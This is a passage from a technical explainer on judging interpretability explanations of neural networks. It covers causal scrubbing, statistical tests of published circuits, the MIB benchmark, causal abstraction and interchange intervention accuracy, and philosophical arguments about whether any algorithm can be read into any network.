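1. D should register "yes", as it would for any other input with that answer. We choose one at random, such as (1, 8, 2).
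2. For (1, 8, 2), A should register "no" and B should register "yes". We choose another random input for each that gives the same result, such as (2, 0, 9) for A and (0, 7, 4) for B.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so we keep the 2 and take A's other inputs from a random example. We do the same for B, keeping the 7.
4. C should not matter, so we give it a random example too.
5. We compute D from these activations and see whether the network still answers yes.

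A now registers "no", although it registered "yes" on the original input. This change is fair because, under the hypothesis, D uses only whether at least one check succeeded. We repeat this many times and compare the network's average loss with its usual loss. On Redwood Research's scale, 0% is the loss when the labels are randomly shuffled, and 100% is the loss of the intact network.

The method was tested on a small network that checks whether parentheses are balanced, using three claims about how the network works. Testing the first claim with the second gave a score of 88%, the first with the third gave 84%, and all three together gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher than a detailed one, and we should compare scores only between hypotheses of similar detail.

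In its simplest form, the standard account of induction heads has a head match only the current token. In a small two-layer language model, this version recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting the head compare three consecutive tokens and adding some other routes for information raised the score to 86%. The simple version described a real part of the mechanism but left out much of what made it useful.

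Causal scrubbing can still accept a bad hypothesis. If "but" appeared in exactly the same reviews as "not", the method could not distinguish a detector of one word from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves something out. Suppose a network uses a shortcut and has other components that suppress the shortcut when it would fail. On data where the shortcut always works, those components only do harm, so a hypothesis that ignores them may seem to explain all of the network's success. Redwood Research also points out an inconsistency in its own use of the method, which permits only swaps that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, even though Redwood was willing to accept hypotheses that preserved performance imperfectly.

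In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and thought that researchers had avoided the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. He now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with practical tasks. A commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. Both could be right, since a network trained on one arithmetic task is much simpler than a general language model.

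### Testing published circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would do. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues devised statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from miniature networks with known programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, one that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

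The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to score higher on a random example. The independence test checks whether the network's performance after the circuit is removed is statistically unrelated to its original performance. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one connection from that path. Connections added this way are presumably useless, so every connection in the proposed circuit should matter more than nearly all of them.

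| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

These tests are strict, but the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 1% lower would therefore fail, while one that scored far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass. A pass means only that the data did not reveal a defect, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real defects.

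In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness, and about half of those in the later-year circuit. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every head in the indirect-object circuit mattered. But Shi and colleagues tested connections within the otherwise complete circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues tested heads and could first remove other heads that might hide a head's contribution.

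They also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So the published circuits captured something real about their models, even though most failed most of the strict tests.

Another result shows that judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it can be misleading. Patching either of the same two circuits with activations from an altered sentence did more damage than patching the entire model. This may be because patching the entire model amounts to running it normally on the altered sentence, while patching only the circuit gives the model conflicting signals. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation.

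### Benchmarks and more readable models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise such comparisons with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers five models and four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question), and specifies which altered inputs to use for the interventions. It compares circuit-finding methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections.

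The benchmark splits faithfulness into two scores because researchers had used the word for two goals. If we plot faithfulness against circuit size, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A method whose circuits scored 0.8 at nearly every size would have a CPR of about 0.8 and a CMD of about 0.2. If they scored 1.2 instead, the CPR would rise to about 1.2 but the CMD would stay at about 0.2. Leaving out heads that lower the model's score for the right answer can therefore improve the CPR, so this measure suits a researcher who wants to know what helps the model succeed. A researcher who wants to explain everything the model does would look for a low CMD.

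Both areas use a linear scale for size, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections determine only about a tenth of the score. This is a drawback if the aim is to find small circuits that people can understand.

Two families of methods did best at finding circuits. One uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. The other learns which connections it can switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects were particularly effective in a competition based on the benchmark. Automatic methods can still do badly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, circuits found by one gradient-based method scored below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases, even on the version of the task used to find them.

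Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace circuits through a more readable substitute for the model. The researchers trained transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are only occasionally active. For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns from the original run and added error terms, like the error nodes used with SAEs. The error terms guarantee that the substitute reproduces the model's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the behaviour. Better evidence comes from changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is based on their judgement of when they had learned something, so it can't be compared with a faithfulness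 score of 25%.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each component had few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

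A small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model does the task the same way. OpenAI's researchers have tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They trained the pair so that a network combining layers from both models would still predict text well.

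## What does it take for a network to carry out an algorithm, exactly or approximately?

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not tell us which algorithm it follows. For example, we may still not know whether the full-sized review network flips its verdicts or looks phrases up in a list. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network carries out an algorithm only if their outputs match and also change in the same way when someone changes their intermediate steps.

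### Two causal models and two maps

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the toy review network, the variables are n, g, h and v, and the rules are the formulas for h and v. We run a model by choosing its inputs and applying the rules in order. We intervene on a variable by overriding its rule and holding it at a chosen value, for example by keeping h at 0.9 whatever the review contains.

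Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, connect the two models with a pair of maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for example by counting any value of h above 0.5 as "negated compliment: yes". The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, so that holding h at 0.9 becomes holding "negated compliment" at "yes". The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

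τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i))

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same values for the algorithm's intermediate variables as well as its output.

In the most common version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has a separate group of units. An alignment map specifies which states of each group count as which values of its variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment is a combination of three operations: ignoring some units, merging the units in each group into one variable, and merging some of that variable's values. They illustrate the merging of values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be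 misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives a better explanation than one with a value for every shade.

An exact abstraction can reveal almost nothing about how a network reaches its answers. If we ignore every unit between input and output, we are left with a table of inputs and answers, which is an exact abstraction of any network that gives those answers. Geiger and colleagues also describe a sorting procedure at several levels of detail, as comparisons of two numbers, as passes through the list, or only as the fact that the list comes out sorted. All of these descriptions are exact, but they explain different amounts. So a claim of exact fit means little until we know which intermediate steps the algorithm includes.

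*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out a computation. Some philosophers would add that the network's states must also represent the right things.

### A network that compares two pairs

The same paper works through a network small enough to check by hand. The network receives two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. (Psychologists use similar tasks to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees.) The proposed algorithm has three steps:

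1. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

The network's first layer has four units, two for each pair:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂), q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

r = max(0, x₃ − x₄), s = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair is above zero, so p + q is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂, which we can call a. Likewise, r + s is the absolute difference between x₃ and x₄, or b. The four units of the second layer compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

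y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 when p = q and B₂ to 1 when r = s. It maps y = 0 to "yes" and any positive y to "no". The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

If every input is 0 or 1, then a and b can only be 0 or 1 too, and the network always agrees with the algorithm.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
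| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

We can use an interchange intervention to test whether the network computes its answers the way the algorithm does. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so a = 0, b = 1, y = 0.01 and the answer is "no". On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs, so p = 1 and q = 0. We then rerun the network on (0, 0, 1, 0) with these values of p and q inserted. Now a = 1 while b is still 1, so the calculation inside the brackets gives 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, y becomes 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm's answer changes in the same way when we take B₁ from the other input, because B₁ and B₂ are then both 0.

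We don't need to repeat this for every pair of inputs. On binary inputs, (p, q) and (r, s) can each only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Every combination gives values of a and b that are already in the table, so the abstraction is exact.

The abstraction is exact only for states that real inputs can produce. If we set p and q both to 5 and b to 0, the first pair counts as matching under the rule because p = q, so the algorithm would answer "yes". But the network would compute a = 10 and y = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no". No input makes p and q both positive, so a researcher can leave such states out of the alignment map, as the definition allows. An abstraction is therefore exact only relative to a set of permitted interventions.

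Geiger and colleagues built a larger version that compares triangles, squares and pentagons, with each shape encoded as two numbers. They used a program to confirm that the network matched the algorithm on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of an input with one source of swapped values, and all 531,441 combinations with two sources.

### When no group of units holds the variable

The algorithm is harder to find in networks that learn the task from examples. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that researchers trained a network to compare pairs and could not find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂. But when they rotated the space of activations, which describes the same activity with different axes, they found that the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

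Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of why a rotation can help. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, it stores the inputs in two units, but rotated by 20 degrees:

u₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

u₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The next layer undoes the rotation and checks whether x₁ + x₂ = 2. The units are at 0.94 and −0.34 on the input (1, 0), and at 0.34 and 0.94 on (0, 1). Suppose we want to give the first run the value of x₂ from the second. If we replace u₂ with its value from the second run, the units are at 0.94 and 0.94, which the next layer decodes as x₁ = 0.56 and x₂ = 1.20. These do not add up to 2, so the output stays at 0, and we might wrongly conclude that the network does not store x₂ separately. If we instead undo the rotation, replace x₂ and rotate back, the units are at 1.28 and 0.60, and the output changes to 1, the correct value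 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention because the variable it changes is spread over several units. A rotation is simple and loses no information. Much more complicated re-descriptions are possible, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose one could make almost any algorithm fit.

### A fit of 100%, 99.5% or 0%

The network that compares pairs stops matching the algorithm perfectly if its inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. Let L be the larger of the two differences and S the smaller. Then

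|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b = (L − S) − 0.99(L + S) = 0.01L − 1.99S

This is positive when S is less than L/199. If S is zero and L is not, exactly one pair matches, and the network correctly outputs "no". But if S is above zero and below L/199, both pairs differ, so the algorithm outputs "yes" but the network still outputs "no". For example, the pairs (0.8, 0) and (0.501, 0.5) have differences of 0.8 and 0.001, and y is about 0.006.

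How well the algorithm fits now depends on which inputs we test.

| Inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Every input is 0 or 1 | 100% |
| a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | about 99.5% |
| All inputs come from the failing region | 0% |

The middle figure follows because, whatever the larger difference is, the smaller one is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that value. The chance that it falls in the lowest 1/199 of this range is therefore 1/199, or about 0.5%.

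The 99.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that always answers "yes" would agree with the network just as often. Two differences drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never exactly zero, so the algorithm answers "yes" almost every time. On random binary inputs, the always-"yes" rule would agree with the network only half the time, so these inputs are the better test of whether the network compares the pairs, even though the failures don't show up on them.

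We can't remove the failures by adjusting the weight of 0.99. A weight closer to 1 shrinks the failing region, but at exactly 1 the output would always be zero and the network would answer "yes" to everything. Changing "equal" to "within 0.004 of each other" doesn't fully repair the algorithm either. The network treats a difference of 0.001 in one pair as a match when the difference in the other pair is 0.8, but not when it is 0.1. What counts as a match in one pair therefore depends on the other, whereas the algorithm computes B₁ from the first pair alone. The few errors reveal this small structural difference, which we couldn't see from the percentage alone.

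### Worst-case and average error

Exact abstraction either holds or doesn't, so Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction to measure how close a network comes to it. Their definition requires choosing a measure of distance between the algorithm's state and the translated state of the network, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the distances in one number.

In one example, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. We translate low-level values into high-level ones by rounding down to the nearest ten. For 27 + 35, the low-level model gets 62, which rounds down to 60, while the high-level model adds 20 and 30 to get 50. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to at least 10, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The high-level model is therefore exactly right 55%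 of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a worst error of 10.

In 2019, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of approximate abstraction that uses the maximum distance over all permitted interventions on the low-level model. This guarantees that no permitted intervention can produce a larger error, but it can make a good approximation look as bad as a poor one. If we count each wrong answer as an error of 1, the network that compares pairs has an average error of 0.005 on uniform differences but a worst-case error of 1, the same as a network that always disagrees with the algorithm.

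How close the fit seems also depends on how we measure distance. In the failing region, y should be 0 but is instead some value below 0.01. If we measured the error in y instead of in the answer, even the worst case would seem tiny. But y never exceeds 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1, so an error of almost 0.01 is nearly as large as its whole range.

A guarantee depends on the worst-case error, but the average error is enough to describe how the network usually works. Researchers usually estimate these errors from samples, which can easily miss the worst case. For the uniform differences, we would need about 600 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If the tests found none, the worst-case error could still be 1.

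How well an algorithm fits a network also depends on where we compare them. In some processes, errors grow at every step. If each step doubles the error it receives, an initial discrepancy of 0.0001 becomes about 0.8 after 13 steps. An algorithm could therefore describe every step almost perfectly and still predict the final result badly. It would get a low score if we compared only the outputs, but a high one if we checked each step separately. Which score is better depends on whether we want to predict what the network will do or to understand how each part works.

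### Interchange intervention accuracy

The most widely used score of this kind for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It is a special case of approximate abstraction where the distance measures only whether the outputs agree, and the distances are averaged. If every inserted value comes from the input the network is already processing, the interventions change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

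The network that compares pairs has an IIA of 100% on binary inputs. When the differences are uniform, its IIA is about 99.5%, because combining the first pair's state from one random input with the second pair's state from another still gives two independent, uniform differences.

An IIA of 50% may mean no fit at all. Suppose a researcher wrongly aligns B₁ with a unit that has no effect on the output, so swapping its activation never changes the network's answer. On random binary inputs, the algorithm predicts a change half the time, so the IIA is 50%. If the researcher chose pairs of inputs that had the same value of B₁ in 90% of cases, the same unit would score 90%. We can interpret an IIA only if we know what an alignment like this would score on the same tests.

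Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, partly because IIA compares only outputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doubles a number and then adds 3. A rival explanation says that it triples the number, takes two-thirds of the result and then adds 3. If the number is 4, the system computes 8 and then 11, while the rival computes 12 and then 11. Their outputs always agree, even when we swap intermediate values between runs.

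Whether the rival is wrong depends on the alignment map. If an 8 in the system must count as an 8 in the explanation, the rival gets the intermediate step wrong. But if the map multiplies the system's intermediate value by 1.5, so that an 8 counts as a 12, the rival is an exact abstraction. IIA cannot distinguish these cases, because researchers can calculate it without saying in advance what each intermediate value means.

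Another reason is that researchers may swap only one variable at a time. Suppose a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 3 and 7, and it answers "yes" if at least four of them are active. A false explanation says that two units check whether the number is at least 3, two check whether it is at most 7, and only the fifth checks both. Under this explanation, all five checks succeed when the number is in range, and changing one still leaves four. When the number is out of range, only two checks succeed, and changing one gives at most three. So swapping any one variable produces the predicted answer, and the IIA is 100%. Swapping two at once exposes the error. If the number is 1 and we replace the activations of the first two units with those for 5, the explanation predicts "yes", because four checks now succeed. The network answers "no", because only two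 of its units are active.

IIA is also measured without changing the units that have no counterpart in the algorithm. These units keep processing the original input, so IIA doesn't show whether changing them would change the answer.

### Where causal scrubbing disagrees

Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method, makes only swaps that should change nothing according to the hypothesis, whereas interchange interventions include swaps that should change the answer. Each method therefore accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

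Suppose a hypothesis claims that component A passes the whole review to component B, which passes it to the output. If this were true, no two different reviews would produce the same state in A or B, so causal scrubbing has no swaps to make. The network runs as usual, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even if A does nothing. An interchange intervention would reveal the mistake by replacing A's activation with its activation on a different review. The algorithm would then predict the verdict for the second review, but the network would still give the verdict for the original.

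Causal scrubbing can also accept a bad hypothesis because it compares average losses, and a rise in loss on one review can cancel a fall on another. Comparing the outputs review by review would reveal both changes.

Conversely, a hypothesis can have a perfect IIA and fail causal scrubbing, because causal scrubbing chooses new inputs separately for each path through the network. Suppose B sends signals both to the output and to another component, C, which also reads the review directly. The network works properly unless C combines information from two reviews while B's direct signal to the output comes from a third. Causal scrubbing can create this mixture, but an ordinary interchange intervention can't. If it changes B, then C and the output receive the same new signal, and if it changes C, the new activation comes from a normal run on a single review. Geiger and colleagues also define a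 "recursive" intervention, which takes its activations from runs that the researcher has already altered and could create the same mixture.

This kind of failure may not be a good reason to reject a hypothesis. The mixture never occurs in the network's normal use, so the failure matters only if we expect the hypothesis to hold for such artificial states too.

### Testing the tests

Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty scores on ten simulated systems with known explanations, to find out which scores can distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one. The systems include a gas of 128 particles (explained by the gas laws), a population of predators and prey, a circuit that adds small numbers, and the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. One is a neural network, a transformer compiled from a short program for ranking numbers.

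For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote out the correct explanation and the alignment map, then broke the match in various ways. They replaced one logical operation with another in the explanation of the adding circuit, fixed one bit of the microprocessor's main register at zero, and raised the density of the gas until the ideal gas law no longer held. They put all the scores on a scale from 0 (no error) to 1, and counted a score as good only if it was at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

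Many of the scores did not intervene on internal states. They compared outputs on ordinary inputs, compared how the outputs varied with the inputs, or measured what information the internal states contained. None of them was reliable. Some gave high errors to correct explanations, others failed to detect many broken ones, and several could be calculated only for certain kinds of system. The scores based on causal abstraction separated correct from broken explanations best and worked on the widest range of systems.

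Méloux and colleagues also propose a new score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It averages the distance between the algorithm's state and the translated state of the network over many random interventions:

CAE = average of D(algorithm's state, τ(network's state))

Here D is any distance measure that suits the variables. Unlike IIA, the CAE requires a complete alignment map, can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and adds random noise to the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The procedure can also change several variables at once.

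They compared the CAE with other scores on six small cases, each with a subtle flaw. In the table, "reduced CAE" means the CAE without the noise.

| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | Reduced CAE | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource also affects the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| A backup path runs through two variables declared irrelevant | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step corrects it | missed | detected | detected |
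| A side effect appears as a step on the way to the output | detected | detected | detected |
| The rule is wrong for a state that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| A step on the way to the output appears as a side effect | missed | detected | detected |

The results for IIA seem to depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented it. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the inserted values come from real inputs, so IIA should miss an error about a state that no input produces. It should also detect when an explanation treats a real step as a side effect, because swapping that step's value changes the system's output when the explanation implies it won't. The table is therefore better evidence that IIA misses some kinds of error than evidence of exactly which kinds it misses.

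The backup path shows why testing an explanation can require changing variables outside it. According to the explanation, an input sets m, m sets the output, and two other variables, a and b, are irrelevant. In the broken version, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if a and b differ. But a and b never differ in normal operation, so the explanation always predicts the output correctly, even when we change m. If we set a and b independently at random, they differ half the time. If m is 0 in half of these tests, the explanation is wrong in a quarter of them.

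An explanation of only the system's normal behaviour can reasonably leave out a path that never operates, if a and b can't differ in any situation we care about. But calling a and b irrelevant implies something false about what would happen if they did differ. That would mislead someone who planned to modify the system or use it on unfamiliar inputs.

But adding noise to everything outside the explanation would be a mistake. In the network that compares pairs, the second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, but it carries the signal from the first layer to the output. Scrambling it would ruin the answers even on binary inputs, where the abstraction is exact. Méloux and colleagues label some variables "internal" in such cases and leave them out of the noise test. A researcher must therefore decide which units omitted from the explanation are intermediate steps and which are supposed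 to be irrelevant, and a wrong decision could hide a flaw. Noise can also push a system into states it would never reach by itself. In the case with the unreachable state, this raised the correct explanation's error and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

The benchmark gives only limited evidence about networks that learn from data, since its one transformer came from a compiler. At most two of the ten systems have any variables for the noise test to disturb, so the case for that test rests mainly on the first two flaws in the table. Méloux and colleagues designed the six cases to look right on ordinary inputs or to fail only under particular interventions, so scores computed without interventions predictably did badly on them. The differences between the causal scores are more informative.

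About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but the number needed depends on how rare the errors are. In an experiment with lists of increasing length, a false explanation of the ranking program was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one in five lists of five numbers and one in fifteen lists of fifteen. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detection was about two and a half times the length of the list. The transformers also grew with the lists, but Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase in tests to the rarity of the error, not to the transformers' internal complexity.

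The CAE evaluates an explanation together with the alignment map that the researcher supplies. It doesn't restrict how complicated the map can be, so a false explanation could pass if someone contrived a map to make it fit.

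## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks, philosophers faced this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to run a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts an early proposal that the object's states must map onto the program's states so that changes in one correspond to changes in the other, a condition that even a rock meets if we allow any mapping.

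### Rocks and walls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object realises every finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed number of states. For a rock and a program that alternates between states A and B, the argument goes like this:

1. Heat, gravity and other outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. Call its states in four successive minutes s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄.
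2. Define "the rock is in A" as "the rock is in s₁ or s₃", and "the rock is in B" as "the rock is in s₂ or s₄".
3. The rock now goes from A to B to A to B, exactly as the program does.

Reading a different program into the same system requires only different definitions. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If every object runs every program, then having a mind can't consist in running the right program.

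Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from a different starting state. If something had nudged the rock into another state, s₅, the definitions would not classify that state as A or B.

But Chalmers found that correct counterfactual behaviour was not enough either. If the rock contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, we can let the dial setting stand for the program's starting state and the clock reading for the number of steps taken. Together they determine which state the program should be in, so we can label every combination with the correct state, including combinations that never occur. The rock then has the right counterfactual behaviour for any program without inputs, although it still computes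 nothing of interest.

Chalmers therefore also required the object to share the program's structure. He described a program's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object. These parts must affect one another according to the program's rules, whatever states they start in. A program with 100 components that can each be 0 or 1 has about 10³⁰ possible states, and we have no reason to expect a rock's parts to follow the rules from every one of them.

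Constructive abstraction has similar requirements for a neural network, but researchers often relax the requirement for separate units by first rotating the activation space.

### A map for every algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the alignment map to re-describe each layer's activations in any reversible way. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network is then an abstraction of it for all interchange interventions.

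| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of texts and digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it | Seems true of language models in practice, but not guaranteed |
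| The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in order, with a unit to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network gives the right answers | True if it has learned the task |

A small example shows the idea of the proof. A network reads only four reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and classifies them correctly. We want it to fit the flipping algorithm, which has a variable for whether the review contains a negation. Each review produces its own pattern of activations in some layer, and we number these patterns from 1 to 4. Our map describes each pattern with two coordinates, both equal to its number. The first coordinate stands for the variable, with 1 and 2 meaning "not negated" and 3 and 4 meaning "negated". The second stands for no variable, but it still identifies the review the network is reading.

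Now we run the network on "good", which has coordinates (1, 1), and insert the first coordinate from "not bad", which gives (4, 1). The algorithm now has a negation and the word "good", so it predicts an unfavourable verdict. No review produces (4, 1), so we can choose which activations it stands for, and we pick some that the network turns into an unfavourable verdict. There are infinitely many of these, because activations vary continuously. After we do the same for the other eleven mixtures, every interchange intervention gives the predicted result.

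This construction doesn't depend on how the network classifies reviews, so we could use the same steps to make the network fit the rival algorithm, which looks phrases up in a list. Sutter and colleagues extend the construction to infinitely many inputs and many layers by giving each pattern a different number on every coordinate.

The map passes a test of counterfactual behaviour because we first worked out what each intervention should do, then defined the map to match. Chalmers's demand for separate parts would rule out the map, since each coordinate depends on the whole layer. But insisting on separate units would also rule out the rotations that seem to reveal real variables.

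### What trained maps achieved

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and building it as the proof describes would take perfect information about the network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training could find maps that worked nearly as well. They kept each network fixed and trained maps to raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), then measured IIA on new interventions. One kind of map used the units as they were. Another was linear and could only rotate or reflect the activations. The third was a reversible, non-linear neural network whose size they could vary.

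One experiment used a small network that compared two pairs of items, with each item encoded as four numbers. After training, the network was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so that difference between layers disappeared.

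They then tried the same network before training. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%, but the most complex maps reached more than 80% in the best of five runs. A network with random weights can't compare pairs, but it passes on information about them, and a powerful enough map can do the comparison itself.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to say whether the first and second of three pairs both matched, or the second and third both did. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately, then combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does, then combines the results with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one for each algorithm, to use that algorithm in the second layer. They then measured how well both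 algorithms fitted each network's second layer.

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions joined by "or" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Two conditions joined by "and" | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm, while the more powerful maps lost the distinction.

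For the network that compares two pairs, one candidate algorithm copied the first item and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, even the non-linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 interventions, IIA on those interventions exceeded 99%, but when they used 1,280,000, it did not exceed 55% even on the training interventions. They conclude that the map was probably too small to fit the very complicated function that the proof describes.

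They also tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of about 100% on untrained versions of all four models.

A model that can't do a task could score 100% on it because every test involved an intervention, in which the map could replace the model's activations with ones that led to the right answer. Without the intervention, the model would still have failed.

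The results for the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, depended heavily on the map's complexity. The model itself began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training.

| Map | When it fitted |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect later in training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Good early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
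| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |

### Which maps should count?

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In these experiments, their scores rose and fell roughly with the model's ability and could be used to tell a right algorithm from a wrong one. Sutter and colleagues admit that such results incline them towards linear maps, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they too may perform part of the computation attributed to the model.

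With the restriction, we would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Researchers have found such variables in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some apparent counterexamples are less serious. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can still pick out the plane containing the circle.

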